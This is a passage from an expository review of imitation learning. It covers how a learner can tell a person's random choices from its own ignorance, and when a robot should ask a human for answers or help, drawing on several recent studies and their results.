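Two answers per obstacle can't reveal every difference between people. One person might follow the 80–20 pattern, while another tosses a coin at 64% of the obstacles, always goes left at another 18% and always goes right at the remaining 18%. For both people, two answers at the same obstacle agree 68% of the time. But their choices have different average entropies, 0.72 bits for the first person and 0.64 for the second, so an imitator that sees only pairs cannot calculate the entropy split exactly. Three answers per obstacle don't help in this symmetric case. Four do, because all four agree at 41% of obstacles for the first person and at 44% for the second.

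Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to *k* independent answers per situation. Their model predicts a mixture of possible probabilities, such as "half of these obstacles are 80–20 and half are 20–80". If this mixture matches the real one, the model's estimate of the person's randomness is correct on average across situations given the same prediction. With *k* answers, the model can approximate the first *k* moments of the mixture (its mean, its variance and so on), and its error shrinks as 1/√k. Two answers are enough if the designer measures randomness by the chance that two independent choices differ, rather than by Shannon entropy.

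Collecting more answers in each situation can also reduce the total number needed. To distinguish a coin from the 60–40 pattern at odds of 100 to 1, an imitator would need about 11,500 answers if the person answered twice at each obstacle, but only about 1,700 if the person answered ten times at each of about 170 obstacles. However, one of Ahdritz and colleagues' procedures needs an amount of data that grows as the number of possible actions to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of answers per situation. The travel agent has 16 possible combinations of answers, which makes 256 possible pairs and 65,536 possible sequences of four.

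### When the second answer comes from a person

The theory needs the two answers to be independent. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numbers, such as steering angles, and uses the covariance between the two predicted answers as the measure of ignorance. With independent answers, this covariance equals the variance of the person's average action across the situations the model can't tell apart. Foglia and colleagues prove that if one answer is a copy of the other, the covariance equals the total variance, so all of the person's randomness counts as ignorance. They take this as confirmation that no model can learn to report its own ignorance from single answers without assumptions about the data.

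A person who remembers their earlier choice may sometimes repeat it to be consistent. Suppose someone repeats their previous answer 36% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Their two answers then agree 68% of the time, the same rate as independent answers from the 80–20 person, so the imitator mistakes the coin tosser for that person. Collecting more pairs of this kind makes the imitator more confident in the mistake.

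The reverse error occurs if the travel agent avoids giving the same recommendation twice. Her answers then agree too rarely, which hides some of the imitator's ignorance. Someone who always switches would produce a V of −0.25 at an even choice, which is impossible for independent answers and so would reveal the problem. But Johnson and colleagues' networks sometimes produced negative estimates because they had too little data, and the researchers added a training penalty to discourage such estimates. If the person switches, that penalty could suppress a negative estimate that would have been a useful warning.

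Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two randomly chosen experts, which avoids the problem of one person remembering their first answer but changes what the imitator learns. If one resident of a house always puts mugs in the left cupboard and another always uses the right, their answers will often differ. The imitator would then treat the choice as random, even though each resident is predictable. To learn about one person, designers could show that person recorded scenes again after a delay, mixed with other scenes, but this requires a second answer for each scene. Johnson and colleagues' experiments used labels from many people or routes generated by programs, so they do not show whether one person's repeated answers are independent enough for this method.

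### Learning the split from artificial tasks

Bergna and colleagues avoid the need for repeated answers by making a strong assumption. They use prior-fitted networks, which train on many artificial tasks and then make predictions in a new task from a set of examples. The designer of an artificial task knows both the underlying curve and how much noise was added to it, so Bergna and colleagues use both as training targets. On a real task, the network then outputs separate estimates of its uncertainty about the curve and of the noise.

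This works only if real tasks resemble the artificial ones. Bergna and colleagues do not settle when that is true, and their noise always follows a bell curve. If a person sometimes swerves left around a post and sometimes right, the "noiseless" action under this assumption would be to drive straight into it. Designers could instead train on artificial demonstrators that choose freely between options, but the result would still depend on how closely they resembled real people.

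*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a more basic objection: the uncertainty in a prediction has no single split into reducible and irreducible parts. The split depends on what the learner will use the prediction for, how it learns, and how it collects data. If a robot only needs to get past a post, either side will do, so there is no relevant uncertainty to reduce. And if the model is wrong, the uncertainty that remains after unlimited data can depend on which questions the learner asked. The trigger for an imitator's questions therefore helps define what it can still learn.

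### Does the separation lead to better questions?

Using images of digits, Mukhoti and colleagues showed that ignoring the distinction between randomness and ignorance can seriously hurt learning when almost all the available images are ambiguous. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also reports that using information gain to choose which examples to label worked better than using entropy, even though entropy better estimated how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove.

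On more ordinary data, the benefit is small. Bergna and colleagues compared networks that chose new examples by uncertainty about the curve with matched networks that chose by total uncertainty. Each started with 1,024 labelled examples and added another 1,024. Choosing by uncertainty about the curve gave a lower typical error in seven of ten comparisons, but by no more than about 1%.

Other studies favour total uncertainty. In a large set of benchmarks for the software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on two tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing by epistemic uncertainty on the tabular data and did at least as well on the photographs. On the tabular data, most methods did no better than a simple network that picked its examples at random. Hofman and colleagues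 suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels are useful. They also note that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the idea of choosing by it.

A learner can also avoid noisy examples too strictly. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) tested several ways of choosing training examples on data about video watching and Uber rides. Choosing them by epistemic variance plus 10% or 20% of the aleatoric variance worked best, and using epistemic variance alone was slightly worse on all three datasets. According to the paper, a learner that avoids noise entirely gets too few examples to learn how noisy the data are. The paper also argues that using the total variance would waste labels on noise, but its main comparison does not include that option.

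That study's epistemic score is the variance between predicted means, which can be zero when the learner knows the average outcome but not how widely outcomes vary. This may explain part of the result.

### Would a perfect estimate help?

If poor estimates were the only problem, a learner that knew its own errors exactly should choose excellent questions. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, using datasets in which several people labelled each image. They treated the people's answers as the true distribution and calculated the model's regret on each image, meaning how much worse its prediction was than the best possible one. If p is the true distribution and q the prediction, the regret under one common measure of loss is KL(p‖q). When a person's answers always split 50–50, the regret is zero once the model predicts 50–50.

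Labelling the images with the highest true regret worked poorly on seven datasets, with subjects from plankton to turkeys. Compared with choosing images at random, it changed performance by between −7.4% and +0.5% when models trained on one label per image, and by between −2.8% and +1.4% when they trained on the full distribution of people's answers. It did better at estimating how old people looked in photographs, where it reduced the error by 7.5% with one label per image and by 2.8% with the full distribution. Choosing images by simple scores, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, generally worked better than choosing them by true regret.

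The reason is that regret measures the current error in one place, while the value of a label depends on how it changes the model everywhere. If R(D) is the average loss of a model trained on data D, the best single question is the situation *x* with the largest value of

R(D) − average over possible answers *y* of R(D with (x, y) added).

An imitator might always err at an obstacle it meets once in 1,000 decisions, and err 10% of the time at one it meets once in ten. Regret is higher at the rare obstacle, but fixing it would prevent only one error per 1,000 decisions, while fixing the common one would prevent ten. The hidden block is a more extreme case, because the robot's regret is high and another answer changes nothing.

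Information gain comes closer to measuring a label's value, but it doesn't measure how much the new knowledge will improve the model's actions. It is also designed for choosing one label at a time, while Hofman and colleagues' learners chose 1,000 per round. Labels for the highest-scoring examples can all provide much the same information, so getting all of them may be little more useful than getting a few.

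The choice of data also explains some of the disagreement. Paplhám and colleagues found that models usually made their largest errors on the images that people found ambiguous. When they trained on one label per image, regret and total loss ranked the images almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.95. On such data, total uncertainty is a good guide to ignorance, so separating randomness from ignorance can help only a little. Mukhoti and colleagues broke this link by filling the pool with ambiguous digits from which the model had nothing more to learn.

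These benchmarks may also make total uncertainty look safer than it would be for an imitator. In a standard test of this kind, the learner requests a label for each image at most once, so an ambiguous image can waste only one query, whereas an imitator can waste a query every time the same free choice comes up.

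## When is a person's inconsistency still worth a question?

Whether more answers can help depends on what the imitator is for. At the travel agency it has to reproduce the agent's probabilities, so it can stop asking once it knows them. Other imitators should leave out the person's slips. If a driver means to go left but slips and goes right on 40% of passes, the imitator should always go left. It then needs to know only which action is more common, which is often easier to learn. It takes about 57 answers on average to tell a 60–40 preference from a 40–60 one at odds of 100 to 1, versus 226 to tell 50–50 from 60–40. But if the two actions are equally common, no number of answers will show which one to copy.

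### Looking for the likelier action

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study an imitator with this second goal. Their expert gives noisy answers, and the imitator tries to match the action the expert is most likely to give. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions, so it is 0.2 for a 60–40 preference and zero for an even one. At each decision, the algorithm does the following:

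1. It estimates the probability of each action and takes the likeliest.
2. It considers every model that still fits the earlier answers about as well as its own, and finds the largest gap between their estimates and its own in this situation. This gap is Δ.
3. It queries the expert if the estimated margin is no larger than a fixed multiple of Δ.

Δ measures epistemic uncertainty, because it shrinks as answers accumulate, however random the expert is. At an exact tie, however, the rule can still lead to endless questions, as an entropy trigger can.

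With two actions, let f be the probability of "left" minus the probability of "right". Its sign shows which side leads and its size is the margin. The learner has an estimate f̂ and queries when |f̂| ≤ Δ. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate is always within Δ of the truth:

|f̂ − f| ≤ Δ.

If |f̂| is larger than Δ, then f must have the same sign as f̂, so the learner can safely act without asking. At an exact tie, f is zero, so the inequality |f̂ − f| ≤ Δ becomes |f̂| ≤ Δ, which is the condition for a query, and the learner asks on every visit. More answers shrink Δ, but they also bring f̂ closer to zero, so the estimated margin |f̂| never exceeds the uncertainty Δ.

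These queries don't help the learner at the tie itself. Sekhari and colleagues measure regret as how many more of the expert's answers the learner mispredicts than it would if it always chose the more likely action. Choosing the less likely action adds |f| to the regret on average, and at a tie |f| is zero. The answers could help only by improving the model's estimates in other situations.

Near-ties also take many questions to resolve. The table applies the rule to a single situation, with Δ set so that an estimate has at most a 1% chance of being off by more than Δ. The last column assumes that a learner would pick the wrong side half the time without asking, and that getting one answer is as bad as making one misprediction.

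| Chance of "left" | Margin | Answers until the learner stops asking | Extra mispredictions per 1,000 visits on the wrong side | Visits needed to repay the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 17 | 800 | 41 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 265 | 200 | 2,650 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 26,500 | 20 | 2.65 million |
| 50% | 0 | No limit | 0 | Never |

The number of answers grows with the inverse square of the margin, while the benefit of each correct choice shrinks with the margin. The number of visits needed to repay the answers therefore grows with the inverse cube. (The full algorithm uses a somewhat larger Δ, so that its guarantee covers the whole run, and would ask more.)

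### The price of small margins

The same imbalance appears in the theorem. For any ε the reader chooses, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + R/ε and queries ≤ T_ε + R·E/ε².

T_ε is the number of visits to situations with a margin of at most ε. R is a limit on the accumulated error of the regression method that fits the model. E, the eluder dimension, measures how many situations in a row a learner can still get wrong after fitting all the earlier ones. The regret bound multiplies the small-margin visits by ε, because mistakes there do little harm, but the query bound counts each visit in full. Exact ties count toward T_ε however small ε is. If one decision in 20 is a tie, the query bound allows at least 5,000 queries in 100,000 decisions, and the derivation above shows that the algorithm would make them.

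A designer could end these queries by adding a tolerance, so that the learner stops asking once Δ falls below, say, 0.1. In the simplified version, Δ falls that low after about 1,060 answers. If the learner then picks the wrong side, f and f̂ have opposite signs but lie within 0.1 of each other, so the true margin is below 0.1 and the mistake adds at most one misprediction in ten visits. The proof already limits the queries made while Δ is large, whatever the margin, so a tolerance would remove T_ε from the query bound. But the designer would have to decide in advance how large a margin matters.

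Ties are less harmless when one choice affects what comes next. For episodes of H steps, the regret bound becomes, in the same shorthand,

regret ≤ H·(sum of T_ε over the steps) + (H/ε²)·(sum of R over the steps).

The small-margin term no longer has a factor of ε, because going around an obstacle on the wrong side might lead to a dead end and ruin the rest of the episode. But if the person goes each way exactly equally often, more answers from them won't show which way leads to the dead end, and the imitator needs information about the outcome instead.

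Usefully, T_ε counts small margins only in situations that the expert's most likely actions would lead to. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver who is confident on familiar roads but may not be in an emergency. If always taking the driver's most likely action would avoid the emergency, the driver's uncertainty in it does not add to T_ε.

### Noisy answers are easier to use than noisy demonstrations

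Asking questions has a large advantage over learning from recordings when the aim is to do better than a noisy expert. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task with H steps in which any learner that sees only recorded demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, or about a million for 20 steps, to do nearly as well as always taking the expert's most likely action. This holds even though the margin is above 1/4 in every state those actions reach. For candidate classes of the same size, the regret bound of their interactive algorithm grows only as about H³.

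Noise can spoil a recording. If a person takes the best action 75% of the time, they get 20 in a row right in only about one episode in 315, so the record rarely shows what to do late in a good run. In the interactive setting, the learner carries out its own action and the expert only says what they would have done, so a slip in one answer doesn't take the learner off course. Foster and colleagues' bounds for random demonstrators were much milder because their imitator only had to match the person's performance, slips included.

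Sekhari and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on Cartpole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. With one expert, the algorithm learned more slowly per episode than DAgger, which queried the expert at every step, but it made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it did better than a learner that queried at every step and received equally noisy answers.

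The test avoided the problem of ties. Its single expert acted perfectly wherever a good policy takes the cart and chose at random everywhere else, so a competent learner would stop encountering ties. The version tested replaced the exact Δ with an approximation from a small neural network, because calculating Δ exactly is impractical for most kinds of model.

### Outvoting mistakes

When inconsistency comes from mistakes, it can be worth asking again in the same situation. If a teacher choosing between two actions is right 60% of the time, the majority of 5 independent answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

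*Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) presents ICREATe, a method that requests feedback both when the robot lacks knowledge and when the teacher's feedback conflicts. It detects missing knowledge from disagreement within an ensemble. To detect conflicting feedback, it uses a separate part of the network to predict how likely the policy is to contradict the teacher's recorded feedback. If either number exceeds its threshold, the system alerts the teacher, who can demonstrate an action, reward or punish the robot's action, or do nothing. If the teacher does nothing and the alert lasts longer than a short grace period (about 1.3 seconds in one model of human reactions), the system counts the robot's action as approved.

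Celemin and Kober first used simulated teachers who gave wrong feedback 40% of the time, even when the system asked for it. They compared ICREATe with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in. Their version of HG-DAgger also made requests, but only about missing knowledge. When the teachers gave only corrections, ICREATe scored 189 on Cartpole and 16.4 on the video game Pong, while HG-DAgger scored 108 and 4.8. Without the rule about silence, ICREATe scored 129 and 12.5. Requests about conflicting feedback therefore provided most of the gain in Pong, while the silence rule provided most of it in Cartpole.

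Fourteen people without a technical background then taught the learner to play a skiing game. Each person tried five versions in random order, for ten minutes each, and a smiley on the screen signalled a request.

| | No requests | Missing knowledge only | Conflicting feedback only | Both | Both, with silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score (closer to zero is better) | −15,387 | −10,872 | −8,554 | −7,752 | −7,034 |
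| Feedback signals given | 14,473 | 13,196 | 12,049 | 10,432 | 9,240 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 68.2 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Requests about conflicting feedback did better than requests about missing knowledge on every measure in the table. This is evidence against a rule that an imitator should never ask where the person is inconsistent. However, the study was small, and these results are averages without significance tests. The game also has better and worse moves, so conflicting feedback was often a sign of a mistake.

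The same trigger would detect the same kind of conflict at a free choice. The policy would contradict about half of the recorded actions there, compared with 40% when a teacher choosing between two actions errs 40% of the time, so a threshold could hardly separate the two cases. The silence rule might end the requests by accident. If the robot passes the post on the left and the teacher sees no reason to object, each silent approval adds another "left" to the data until the conflict fades. That would be harmless at the post, but at the travel agency it would gradually remove the variety that clients want.

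### Keeping one option

If the options really are equally good, the imitator can pick one without asking at all. Valletta, Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2021), in *Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation*, delete the conflict from the training data:

1. A network predicts the average action in each situation and the variance around it.
2. The algorithm selects the points where the variance exceeds a threshold and groups nearby ones into clusters.
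3. In each cluster, it finds the most common action and deletes the examples that differ from it by more than a set distance.
4. It retrains the policy on what remains.

The first step uses a unimodal network. It would be a poor policy where the person is free to choose between actions, but its wide spread helps locate the conflict. The method resembles Chernova's option classes, except that it handles continuous actions and keeps only one option.

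Valletta and colleagues tested it on a robot arm steering around obstacles. Success rose from 60% to 100% with one obstacle and ten demonstrations, and from zero to 100% with two obstacles and eight demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Before the change, the policy averaged the two routes, so the arm slowed down, stopped or drifted at the single obstacle, and hit one of the two obstacles in every trial of the other task.

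Valletta and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the options being equivalent. It would therefore go wrong at the Maniformer team's hidden block, as option classes would. If the most common action in a cluster is a shared bad habit, the algorithm keeps the habit. Valletta and colleagues suggest letting the robot ask its teacher about the uncertain regions, which would allow each cluster to be checked before anything is deleted.

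### Asking for something other than an action

A person can often say directly whether the side matters, which is a better way to find out than collecting one more "left" or "right". The answer "either side is fine" would settle the question at once, which an exact tie between left and right choices can never do.

An imitator can also treat ordinary feedback as describing a set of acceptable actions. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) interprets each human correction as indicating a region of actions rather than a single correct one. One correction usually leaves some poor actions in the region, so the method combines successive corrections and trains the policy to stay within the resulting set. This is less work for the person than listing every valid action, though the robot must be able to interpret each kind of correction.

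Sometimes the robot needs to know why the person's behaviour varies. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to attend to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

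exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The data depend only on the product of β and θ. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations given in the same way can separate indifference from inattention.

The method looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them, and uses a language model to set aside those that are probably irrelevant. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The robot learned the person's priorities significantly better from these targeted requests than from random queries or further passive data collection.

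The new demonstrations still require the person to control everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two possible paths and asks which the person prefers. It keeps its beliefs about the well-demonstrated features and resets those about the neglected ones. It then picks the pair of paths with the highest information gain and tells the person which features to compare. In simulation, starting from the partly reset beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, resetting these beliefs and telling people which features to compare each improved the result significantly.

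When a person is asked to compare two paths, their answer can still be random. If the paths differ only in their distance from the laptop and the person doesn't care about that distance, the model predicts that they will choose each path half the time. The robot then has to infer their indifference from a series of random answers. Adding "no preference" as an option would let the person express it in a single answer.

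### Act, ask or learn

A robot should also choose between asking what the person wants and asking for help with doing it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate the two. Their robot samples ten plans, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which descriptions fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The system keeps every option that scores above a threshold, which the researchers set on 80 examples so that the kept options should include all the acceptable ones at least 85% of the time. The robot's response depends on what is left:

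- If one plan remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question in words, such as which bin the person wants.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control, and trains on the corrections.

The system merges descriptions that mean the same thing before it judges them. If two ways of gripping a cup both put it in the same bin, they count as one option, and the robot has no reason to ask about them. Merging filters out free choices that don't change the described outcome, which an ensemble's spread cannot do.

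When given ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in a bin, the robot succeeded in 50% of runs if it asked no questions, 65% if it could ask, and 80% after it had also learned from corrections. Each figure comes from 20 runs. The next table shows the average share of each run during which a person had to intervene.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
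| Block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of intervention because answering is easier than steering the robot. But reading a question and replying can take much longer than one control step, so the figures probably understate the effort their method requires. For the block, the method's lead over HG-DAgger is small enough that counting questions differently could reverse it. On the other hand, HG-DAgger requires the person to watch the robot constantly, which the table doesn't count.

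With this method, the robot also asks about outcomes the person may not care about. If someone says "move the cup to a bin" and would be happy with either one, both options remain, so the robot asks which to use. The researchers designed it this way so that the robot wouldn't guess at an unstated wish. The answer replaces the instruction only for the current task, so the same person could face the same question the next day.

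### Is the answer worth the interruption?

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to request help according to what the help is likely to achieve. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain while a person supervises from a distance and can set waypoints for it. From 134 simulated missions, it learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. Training rewarded the robot for exploring new area and for requests that led to progress, and penalised it for requests that didn't. The trained robot requested help mostly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it also predicted that the person would be useful.

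Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking objects the robot had detected. With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 square metres on average, compared with 596 when it sent an alert every time it got stuck or stopped covering new ground, and 569 with no alerts. It sent 10.7 alerts per session instead of 17.0, and 63% of them led to an intervention and further progress, compared with 47% of the simpler alerts. People rated their workload at 39 out of 100, compared with 44 with the simpler alerts and 52 with none. They did not rate the alerts as significantly more useful, or trust the robot significantly more.

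A robot that makes progress after asking for help might have recovered anyway, so Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. Help added 7.7 square metres of explored area on average. This comparison suits free choices well, because if two tunnels are equally good, a person's choice between them adds nothing, however unpredictable it is, and the robot has no reason to ask. But the robot in this study was asking to be rescued, not learning how to act. The study also measured success by area explored, so the robot would never ask about two tunnels that were equal by that measure, even if the person cared which one it took.

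For an imitator that learns, the benefit of a question is the improvement it brings over all later visits, and the drawbacks include the interruption and the time to answer. After five "lefts" and five "rights" at the same obstacle, one more choice provides about 0.06 bits of information. If asking "does it matter which side?" took as long as ten such choices, it would save time overall once it replaced more than ten of them. The imitator would need to store the answer and apply it to similar obstacles to avoid asking again at each one.

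People can't always answer such a question reliably. The travel agent varied her recommendations but couldn't have written down the probabilities. An operator may reach for the hidden block with the nearer hand without thinking, and may not realise that the robot can't see it. If the operator says that either hand will do, the robot will wrongly treat the choice as free.
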